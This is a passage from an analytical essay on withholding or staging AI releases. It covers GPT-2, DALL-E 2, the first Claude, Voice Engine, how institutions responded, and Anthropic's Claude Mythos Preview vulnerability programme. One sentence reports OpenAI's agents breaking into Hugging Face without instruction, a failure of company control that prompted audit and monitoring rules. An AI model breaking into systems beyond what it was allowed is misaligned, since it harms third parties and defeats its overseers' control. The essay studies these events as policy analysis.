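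Stability AI had by then removed most explicit images from the training data of a later version of Stable Diffusion. But it couldn't recall the earlier version, which people kept using and modifying. OpenAI's caution limited what offenders could do with DALL-E 2 but didn't affect what they did with Stable Diffusion.

The exposure claim also doesn't fit this abuse well. Zhang counted image generators among the deceptive technologies that awareness would make harmless. Awareness can stop a viewer from believing a fake photograph of a politician, but a child whose face appears in a sexual image suffers even if every viewer knows the image is fake. Police and internet companies can limit the damage afterwards by pursuing offenders and removing the pictures, but neither response requires the public to have had the generator first.

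### The chatbot that Anthropic didn't release

Amodei, who had helped write OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, later faced a similar choice as chief executive of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. According to NDTV, Amodei later explained that he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely.

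The race started anyway. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a report based largely on unnamed insiders, says that OpenAI had been working on its own assistants and had considered launching one with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022 it heard rumours of Anthropic's project, and Altman told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

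Amodei estimates that the world "probably" gained a few months from the decision. This is plausible, because if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, OpenAI could presumably have responded as quickly as it did in November. But if the insiders are right, Anthropic's project also hastened OpenAI's release, which might have waited until March without the rumours. A company that builds a powerful model and keeps it private can still speed up its rivals if they find out about it.

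Few people outside Anthropic could use those months to prepare, because the public didn't know about the model. In Toner's terms, the delay postponed the end of the adaptation buffer without starting it any earlier. It gave Anthropic more time for its own safety research, which may have been valuable, but gave schools and governments no warning. By contrast, Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. That is evidence for the exposure claim, although people were responding to a finished, publicly available product. An announcement without access might have had a weaker effect.

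Amodei believes Anthropic probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of the decision. He told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut", and compared it to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Similarly, OpenAI gets more customers by releasing than by waiting, whether or not Anthropic holds back.

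Holding a model back can change what others believe about the company. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studies costly signals, which are commitments that are credible because the sender loses something by breaking them or, in some cases, by keeping them. Perrigo reports that many people concerned with AI safety trusted Anthropic more because it had given up money and fame. But the signal came too late to influence OpenAI, which had heard about a rival chatbot months before Anthropic publicly explained its choice to hold the model back. If Anthropic had publicly promised in the summer of 2022 not to release first, OpenAI might have had less reason to hurry, but every other company would have learned that such a chatbot was possible.

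### Voice Engine and the banks

In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a tool that could imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording, but didn't release it to the public. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI said people needed to understand where the technology was heading whether or not it ever released the tool widely. The company allowed small-scale tests. GZERO Media reported that users had to get consent from anyone whose voice they imitated and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. A hidden watermark let investigators trace each recording.

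OpenAI also gave banks a specific warning. Many let customers identify themselves by speaking a set phrase over the phone, and Biometric Update reports that OpenAI urged the banks to phase this out.

The warning didn't reach or persuade every bank. At a Federal Reserve conference on 22 July 2025, nearly 16 months later, Altman said that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" and said AI had "fully defeated" the method, according to Banker & Tradesman (2025). American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, published the following week, describes banks as still rethinking how far they could rely on biometric checks. Altman gave no figures, and "apparently" suggests that he was repeating what others had told him. Many banks may nonetheless have stopped using voice logins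 because of the warning.

One reason for the delay may be that banks were getting contradictory advice. ValidSoft's *Real Human?* (2024), published within two weeks of the announcement, called retreating from voice authentication misguided. ValidSoft sells voice authentication, and OpenAI benefits when people think its unreleased tools are powerful, so both had an obvious interest. A bank couldn't tell from a press release which company was right. If OpenAI had offered to test Voice Engine against a bank's own login, with customers' permission, the bank would have found out whether its system was safe without teaching criminals anything.

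OpenAI's advice to banks also didn't include a deadline like the ones security researchers set for software makers. OpenAI couldn't have said with confidence when cloned voices would become widely available, because other developers' tools were already in circulation.

Those other tools make Voice Engine an imperfect test of warning without release. In January 2024, two months before the announcement, thousands of people in New Hampshire received an automated call in an AI-generated voice. CX Today's *OpenAI Warns Businesses to Phase Out Voice-Based Authentication* cites a study by the security company Pindrop, which found that fraudsters were already using synthetic voices to get past automated telephone checks. Some had changed the email and home addresses on customers' accounts, which can let a thief intercept the bank's security codes. Pindrop sells protection against such fraud, which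 is a reason for some caution about its findings too.

If Pindrop is right, banks had been warned about the danger and exposed to it, and some still kept using voiceprints. This is evidence against both the hope that a warning is enough and the claim that institutions adapt once a capability is in use. It suggests that a public release of Voice Engine might have increased fraud without persuading the slowest banks to change. Altman didn't think withholding the tool would protect them for long. Fortune (2025) quotes him as predicting that "some bad actor" would release something similar, since it wasn't very difficult to make.

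### The missing comparisons

Each of the four cases leaves its most important question open.

| Model | How long the developer held it back | What nobody can observe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Nine months, or about six until an outside copy appeared | Whether anyone would have misused the full model in February 2019 |
| DALL-E 2 | Nearly six months with a waiting list | How long offenders would have waited for an open model if Stability AI had not published one |
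| First Claude | Until March 2023, up to a year | When OpenAI would have launched a chatbot if Anthropic had released first, or had never built one |
| Voice Engine | At least 16 months | Whether banks would have acted sooner if anyone could have used it to imitate their customers |

The cases aren't independent either. GPT-2's critics and defenders shaped how the same few companies thought about later releases, and several of the same people made the decisions. Four cases from two companies are also weak evidence about how a developer with no reputation for caution would behave, or about models that can do much more damage.

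Even people involved in GPT-2's release disagree about why OpenAI was cautious and whether it was too cautious. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes Brundage's reply to OpenAI's 2025 account. He denied that the company's caution rested on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly, and wrote that OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared what it learned at each step. The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since it cites the risks of spam, impersonation and fake news and doesn't mention a sudden leap to AGI. But OpenAI didn't specify in February 2019 how much misuse it expected from an immediate release, so the lack of visible misuse in November doesn't show whether the caution was excessive.

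## Records of how quickly institutions responded

A demonstration can convince everybody and still achieve little if the organisations that need to act take years to do so. To measure this delay, it helps to date three events separately: an institution's first reaction, its written rule, and the point at which its protections actually make people harder to harm. A school might block a chatbot within weeks, publish a policy two years later, and still set homework that the chatbot can do.

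| Danger | Became public | First reaction | Written rule | Working protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that do students' work | November 2022 | New York City schools restrict ChatGPT, January 2023 | 19% of universities worldwide had a formal policy in 2025 | Partial, and the evidence conflicts |
| Undisclosed AI writing in journals | November 2022 | *Science* bans AI-written text, January 2023 | 87 of 100 leading journals by October 2023 | Very little by early 2025 |
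| General-purpose AI in the EU | November 2022 | Governments were already drafting rules | AI Act, in force August 2024 | Duties apply from August 2025 |
| Sexual deepfakes in the US | Late 2017 | Reddit closes the main forum, February 2018 | Virginia, July 2019; federal law, May 2025 | Platforms must remove images from May 2026 |
| "Nudification" apps in the EU | June 2019 | Maker withdraws the first well-known app, June 2019 | July 2026 | Ban applies from 2 December 2026 |
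| AI-voiced robocalls in the US | January 2024 | Regulator's ruling, February 2024 | The same ruling | A fine in September 2024 |
| AI models that hack | April 2026 | US testing agreements, May 2026 | Voluntary accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The last column is the least certain, since a legal duty protects people only if companies comply with it.

### Schools and universities

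New York City's school system, the largest in the US, restricted ChatGPT less than two months after its release (Price, 2023, *New York City’s Public Schools Reverse Their Ban on ChatGPT*). Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked it (Education Week, 2023). New York schools could still ask for access, as they could for YouTube, so the restriction was not a complete ban (Banks, 2023, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*). Banks, who ran the school system, lifted the restriction on 18 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release. He blamed "knee-jerk fear" for the first response and promised teachers a toolkit.

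Written policies came much more slowly. In May 2023, fewer than 10% of schools and universities followed formal guidance on AI, according to UN News' *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms*. By 2025, 19% of universities worldwide had a formal policy, according to a UNESCO survey cited in Media & Learning's *OECD urges systematic policies as GenAI use in universities becomes near-universal*. EdCentral's *Two-thirds of higher education institutions have or are developing guidance on AI* gives a higher figure, but it includes unfinished guidance and covers only universities that host a UNESCO chair or network. In the US, slides published by Quality Matters report that 23% of respondents to a 2024 survey said their institution had an acceptable-use policy for AI, compared with 39% in 2025.

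A university can have a policy without having decided much. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (2025) cites a study of the top 100 American universities in which none banned generative AI tools and 57 left the decision to each instructor. *Beyond Detection* (2026) found a total ban in 14 of 91 university policies from a different collection.

In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026), Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues studied whether instructors at one American university changed how they assess students. They used a language model to read 36,357 syllabi and calculated how much of each grade depended on work that students did unobserved, such as essays and take-home exams. For the median student, this share was half or less before the covid pandemic, rose to nearly 100% in late 2020, and had fallen to about 60%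 by the time ChatGPT came out. It then stayed between 50% and 63%, with no visible break.

During the pandemic, the same university changed most of its assessments within months because it had to. ChatGPT gave instructors a reason to change but didn't force them to. They may have seen little urgency, since grades barely changed. The researchers could rule out an average rise of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, even in courses that relied entirely on unobserved work. They suggest that instructors' adaptation may partly explain this, but most of the change in assessment they found was a return from pandemic arrangements. Their data are also limited because instructors upload syllabi voluntarily, the archive lacks some large programmes such as computer science, and an instructor can set a harder essay without changing how much it counts.

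British students report much more change. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) found that 65% of 1,054 undergraduates agreed in December 2025 that their assessment had "changed a lot" because of AI, up from 56% in the previous survey. In the 2024 survey, which worded the question differently, only 32% reported any change. Students may be counting new rules and harder questions, which the American study would miss, and universities in the two countries may also have behaved differently. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) partly supports the British students' reports. It cites research on UK universities that found a shift towards oral exams and assessing how students produce their work, while most of the leading universities had opted out of AI detectors.

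Some instructors have changed their exams in response to AI, but this does more to keep grades accurate than to help students learn. *To Police or to Guide* (2026) describes computer science instructors who moved to paper exams, and a course that fails anyone who scores below 50% on the exams combined. The 50% rule catches students who let AI do their programming assignments, but it doesn't teach them to program.

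### Academic journals

Journals wrote rules much faster than universities did. *Nature* published an article about the problem in December 2022, *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, issued a position in February. *Publishers’ and journals’ instructions to authors on use of generative artificial intelligence* (Ganjavi, Eppler and colleagues, 2024) reports that in October 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, 87 of the 100 highest-ranked journals had guidance on their websites, but only 24 of the 100 largest publishers did. Twelve journals had rules that contradicted their own publisher's.

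Less prominent journals followed. *Generative artificial intelligence (GAI) usage guidelines for scholarly publishing* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2024, 95% of the top 200 medical journals and about 87% of a random sample of the rest had guidance for authors. Journals could act quickly because an editor can change the instructions to authors without legislation or staff retraining, and the ethics committee had given them wording to copy.

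But the rules have had little visible effect. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals. About 70% had an AI policy by January 2025, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose their use of AI. Judging by word patterns in 5.2 million papers, AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. Since most of the policies allow AI, disclosure is a better test of whether they work. The study searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI use. The disclosure rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025, when an estimated 40 or so papers used AI for each one that disclosed it.

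Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy. About 70% of the journals had one, so this is roughly the share expected if the policies made no difference. The comparison is crude because He and Bu didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers. Still, measuring adaptation by counting policies would have suggested in 2025 that journals had largely dealt with the problem.

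### Deepfakes and robocalls

Deepfakes began spreading in late 2017, when a Reddit user started posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. Reddit closed the main forum within months. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in July 2019, and Texas and California passed laws against deceptive election videos the same year. Many other states followed, but courts blocked some of these laws. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a newer California law on election deepfakes because it restricted too much speech.

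Congress took far longer to act. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, so victims had no federal right to quick removal until May 2026, about eight and a half years after the first deepfakes. For most of that time, the capability was public and in use. The bill was introduced in June 2024, after teenage boys had used AI apps to make nude pictures of their classmates and the girls and their parents had campaigned for a law. It became law only 11 months later.

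The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, has a similar history. The first well-known app, DeepNude, appeared in June 2019. Its maker withdrew it within days of press coverage, but copies kept circulating. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban. Legislators added one after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people that winter. The amendment took effect in July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

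American regulators responded to AI-voiced robocalls far more quickly. On 21 January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. On 8 February, 18 days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, which makes most such calls illegal unless the recipient has agreed to them. The FCC didn't need a new law from Congress, and it had already opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November.

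Even in this case, issuing the ruling was easier than using it to protect people. In September 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million, but under a law against faking the caller's number, which would have applied equally to a human voice. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. A fraudster abroad has even less to fear from the FCC. Kramer said he made the calls to alert people to the dangers of AI. If so, his demonstration worked, but it deceived voters, and playing the FCC a recording might have been enough.

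### General-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act

National governments in the EU started adding provisions on general-purpose AI to the AI Act a year before ChatGPT's release, so the dates only partly support the credit ChatGPT often gets for putting them there. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, regulated AI systems by their intended use and had no specific provisions for models that people can use for almost anything. The governments began adding them in November 2021 and agreed on their version a week after ChatGPT's release, leaving most of the details for later.

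In June 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use, the European Parliament voted to add specific duties for developers of models like the one behind it to the draft AI Act. The final law came into force in August 2024, and the duties began to apply a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT probably made these rules stricter and more detailed. But legislators were already working on the Act when ChatGPT was released, and they would have taken much longer to produce a law from nothing.

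### Governments in 2026

On 5 May 2026, about a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the American government's CAISI examine their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). These were the government's first new agreements with AI companies after the announcement. Anthropic and OpenAI had already made similar agreements in 2024.

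In June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and cybersecurity. It led to a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which the government kept confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, shows campaigners still asking the White House to publish it. While the framework was confidential, outsiders couldn't judge whether the reviews protected anyone, and other governments couldn't copy them.

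The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

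The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it set its first deadlines, for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls four central goals of the accord. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines. Only one of these measures, an export directive in June, forces an AI company to do anything.

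In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives Mythos Preview much of the credit for policymakers' new interest. He writes that Anthropic and others had warned for years, but most policymakers looked only at what AI could already do and found it mundane, until Mythos Preview proved "beyond doubt" that AI had strategic importance. Amodei heads the company that made the model, so he has an obvious stake in this account. His second explanation for why earlier warnings achieved little is more persuasive. Before the dangers took a definite form, legislators didn't know what to require, and a law written too early could have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real risks. A demonstration can therefore help even legislators who already believe the warning, by showing them what the law has to deal with.

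The dates fit Amodei's account best for May and June. By September, officials had also seen AI systems do real damage without being told to, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. The accord's contents suggest that the break-in mattered, since internal monitoring and outside audits are meant to make companies control their own models, and that control failed in July. The June order covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, which is closer to what Mythos Preview demonstrated. These matches are only suggestive, because the administration could have had several reasons for each measure.

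Nobody can tell whether the public announcement was necessary, because officials might have acted just as fast after a private briefing and a test of the model. They also had their own uses for powerful AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists agreements made in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks.

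### Daily use, incidents and warnings

As the exposure claim predicts, schools and journals reacted within weeks of ChatGPT's release, while nothing comparable followed OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2. But daily use did much more to prompt first reactions than to produce protection. After three years in which millions of students used ChatGPT, the university in the American study had barely changed its grading.

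Incidents with identifiable victims seem to prompt governments to act more than either demonstrating a capability or withholding it. The robocalls, the fake nudes of schoolgirls and the Grok images each led to a rule, though the capability had been available for years. If governments wait for victims, a harmless demonstration may not be enough to make them act, and withholding a capability may only delay the incident that would have.

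Expert warnings have the weakest record, but they have had some effect. OpenAI's 2024 warning about voice logins didn't persuade every bank. But in 2025 California and New York passed laws requiring AI developers to disclose their safety procedures, before any AI system had caused the kind of catastrophe the laws address. Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass them. The laws are modest, and most legislators had presumably tried a chatbot by then, so the warnings weren't the only influence.

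Who has the authority to act may affect the speed of a response more than what prompts it. Robocalls and sexual deepfakes both had sympathetic victims, but the FCC already had a law it could apply to AI voices. Laws against sharing intimate photographs often didn't cover faked ones, and federal law largely protected platforms from liability for what their users posted. The delay before action, *a* in the timing model, was 18 days for the robocall ruling, about a month for the testing agreements and more than seven years for the federal deepfake law.

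A developer that withholds a hacking-capable model until open-weight models catch up has roughly four to seven months. In that time, it can reasonably hope for voluntary agreements and rulings under existing laws, but not for new legislation unless the bill is already well advanced. Legislators could help regulators respond faster by giving them broader powers in advance, at the risk that officials misuse those powers.

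### Public opinion

The American public seems to have grown more concerned about AI after ChatGPT's release, though not right away. In November 2021, 37% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life. In December 2022, two weeks after the release, the figure was 38%. By August 2023 it was 52%.

Most of those people hadn't tried ChatGPT. Pew found that only 18% of adults had used it by July 2023, so news coverage probably did more than personal experience to raise concern. During those months, an open letter also called for a pause in AI development and prominent researchers warned of extinction, and the surveys can't separate the effect of these events from ChatGPT's. By early 2025, 34% of adults had used ChatGPT, but Pew's measure of concern was still at 50% that June.

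Some worries about AI have faded among its frequent users. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, published in 2026, 95% of British students used AI. The share who said false results made them less likely to use it for their studies fell from 51% to 35% in a year. This may be a sensible response, since the models had become more accurate. Students may also have stopped checking the results, because dangers can be easier to ignore once a technology is familiar.

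### Measuring readiness in advance

Response times become known only after the event. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues propose a way to estimate beforehand how well a country would cope. Companies test what a model can do, but the harm also depends on where people use it, which few risk assessments measure. The framework sorts a country's characteristics into vulnerability (background conditions that make harm more likely), coping capacity (the ability to respond to an attack and recover from it) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures to reduce the danger).

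For hacking, an assessor might measure a country's vulnerability by how heavily it relies on digital services. Coping capacity could include how quickly organisations install patches and how many security specialists the country has. The researchers suggest estimating the number of specialists from the number of people who use the programming site GitHub. Adaptive capacity could include training programmes and security standards. For biological and chemical attacks, the corresponding measures include the population's health, stockpiles of medicine, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The framework doesn't yet cover deepfakes, fraud or education.

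When Gandhi and colleagues tried their framework on Australia, they found some plausible weaknesses, such as gaps in medical stockpiles and poor security practices in government. But they couldn't say whether the country was ready, because they had no agreed standard of readiness and no scores from other countries for comparison. Much of the data was out of date, and they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use. They also don't know how much weight each measure deserves, and they present the framework as a preliminary aid to planning.

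Such scores can mislead. For biological risks, the Australian trial drew on the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the US first for pandemic preparedness. Covid arrived a few months later, and the US had one of the highest death rates among rich countries. The index gave credit for plans and laboratories, which are easier to count than a government's willingness to use them. An AI readiness score could mislead in the same way if it counted policies, as the journals' disclosure rules suggest. Measuring how many days hospitals take to install an urgent patch would be harder, but it would give a developer a much better idea of how long to wait before releasing a model that can hack.

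## Case report: Claude Mythos Preview, given first to defenders in 2026

Anthropic had no such measurement in April 2026, when it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. It announced what the model could do, gave about 50 organisations access for defensive work, and said it didn't plan to make the model generally available. This is the most complete test so far of announcing a capability while withholding the model, because Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it has found and outsiders have checked some of them.

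| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders |
| 22 May | Anthropic publishes its first results |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few defenders |
| 12 June | Anthropic shuts off both models after a US export directive |
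| 25 June | News breaks that the US government has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| August | Z.ai announces its open-weight model GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | Anthropic lets more security professionals apply for its hacking-capable models |
| 24 November | British officials report a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September |

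### What the first partners received

Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software many others depend on. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public announcement.

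The announcement described three examples of flaws that Mythos Preview had found and programmers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the third example, Mythos Preview combined several flaws in the core of Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Outsiders could check these examples, but Anthropic had chosen which ones to describe.

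Anthropic didn't expect defenders to finish before rivals caught up. It wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. A head start could therefore give defenders time for only the most important repairs.

### The first six weeks

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't say how many of the flaws the partners had fixed, but it reported that the latest software release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual.

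Anthropic gave much fuller figures for open-source software, where it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects itself.

| Open-source flaws, to 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Possible flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Of those, flaws that people had assessed | 1,752 |
| Assessed flaws that proved real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
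| Assessed flaws that proved high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 |

The numbers fall at each step because people have to do the work. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, reproduce each flaw and reassess its severity. They or Anthropic then check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers, the programmers who look after the project. In May Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws, more than it had sent to maintainers so far.

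Some maintainers, already dealing with many worthless AI-generated reports from other people, asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Other maintainers preferred to get the findings immediately, and Anthropic sent them 1,129 without human review. Anthropic's estimate of 530 serious reports therefore relies partly on the model's own ratings.

In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a mailing list for open-source security that the dashboard showed 97 patches and 1,596 reports to 281 projects, counting flaws of every severity. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days it allows for a fix, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling flaws was already overloaded.

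The first reason was fair in May, only 45 days after the announcement. Anthropic also said maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. If that average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the flaws still waiting for one, so the typical delay is longer.

### Mozilla, the best case

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes 271 of the April fixes to an early version of the model, all in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw. Among the flaws Mozilla described from its wider effort, one was 15 years old and another was 20.

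A high rating doesn't mean an attacker could have taken over a computer with that flaw. Firefox has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine flaws. Mozilla also doesn't build exploits to test how dangerous each flaw is, because it would rather spend the time fixing more flaws.

Mozilla had prepared before it received Mythos Preview. After Anthropic sent it an earlier batch of flaws in February, Mozilla's engineers built a system that directs an AI model to one file, asks it to find a flaw, and makes it prove the flaw with a working test. They refined the system with Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, and linked it to their existing tools for sorting reports and shipping fixes. When Mythos Preview arrived, they only had to swap it in. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

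Anthropic points out that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. Some of that increase comes from Mozilla's better system, so the comparison exaggerates the new model's improvement. The system's contribution also suggests that a software maker that waited for access before preparing would have wasted part of its head start.

Mozilla also published a small sample of its bug reports early. It normally keeps them private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, but it wanted to persuade other projects to start using AI in this way. This demonstration by a defender carried less risk than most because the flaws already had patches.

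### Why companies fix their own code faster

A company that finds a flaw in its own software can skip most of the steps that delay open-source repairs. It doesn't have to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real. Its engineers know the code, and it can pay them to put other work aside. Anthropic gives this as the main reason customers of its scanning tool, Claude Security, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

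Those customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already generally available. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since Anthropic didn't say how severe the customers' flaws were. But they suggest that how quickly a flaw is fixed can depend more on who controls the code than on which model finds it. Anthropic's own systems may be another example. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), the company fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, though an "issue" could be much less serious than a flaw in a browser.

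### How many flaws have maintainers fixed?

Anthropic reports on open-source repairs through a dashboard of totals and a public ledger of individual findings. The ledger at first lists findings only as hashes, with details to follow. The security company VulnCheck compared the two in early September and counted 202 fixed flaws in the ledger, while the dashboard reported 421 (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

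| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent to maintainers, on the dashboard | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The May ledger figure comes from VulnCheck, which noted in June that the figure hadn't changed since the ledger's launch. The November dashboard figures are from Anthropic (2026), and the November ledger figure is from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

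Part of the difference comes from timing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the dashboard counts a patch once it lands, but Anthropic publishes a finding's identifiers only after its disclosure window closes. That window normally stays open for about 45 days after a patch, to give users time to install it. By September, Anthropic had also updated the ledger in bulk only twice.

But this explanation doesn't account for the November figures. If maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September, the 45 days would have passed for all of them by late October, and the ledger should have listed about that many fixes. It listed 217, only 15 more than in September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in the meantime. Garrity had already found that Anthropic's separate lists of official identifiers didn't match the main ledger, and suspected that nobody was checking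 the lists properly. Poor bookkeeping seems more likely than invented patches, but outsiders can confirm only the lower figure.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives 217 repairs as the result of the whole project. This understates the result, because the count covers open-source findings and leaves out the partners' repairs to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws in one month.

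Garrity's calculation that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of the findings is also misleading. Nobody had examined most of the 26,153 findings, so maintainers could not have fixed them. A fairer calculation counts only the flaws that Anthropic reported. By the dashboard's figures, maintainers had patched 6% of those as of May and 12% as of early November. Over the same period, the number of reports without a patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

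Many of those reports were recent, but the September ledger already listed about 2,300 findings as fixed or as reported and still open. Even if all 629 patches on the November dashboard were for these older reports, maintainers had fixed little more than a quarter of them after at least two months. Some of the other reports were probably wrong or unimportant, so fewer dangerous flaws remain open than these totals suggest.

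Anthropic also had far more confirmed flaws than it had reported to maintainers. By 2 November reviewers had confirmed 6,009, but the dashboard showed only 1,862 reports from the reviewed group. It showed another 3,225 that Anthropic had sent directly, which might include false alarms. Some confirmed flaws may already have had a fix, and Anthropic says it decides when to contact maintainers partly by how many reports they already have.

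Pacing the reports eases the load on maintainers, but other people, including attackers, can find the same flaws before they are reported. Garrity found 18 cases in the September ledger where somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. By November the ledger listed roughly 1,654 findings as duplicates.

### Can outsiders trust the findings?

In April, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the 271 zero-days that Mythos had found in Firefox "an extraordinary number" (*Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, 2026). By June, he thought there was "something fishy about the data" (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). He wrote that almost nobody had patched the flaws and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it while refusing to release details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers replied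 that he couldn't know that either without the missing data.

Anthropic answers that disclosure has to lag behind discovery, because publishing a flaw before users have the patch would help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, but it doesn't explain why the ledger still didn't match the dashboard in November, or why Anthropic gave no total for its partners' repairs, even though it could have published one without identifying any flaw.

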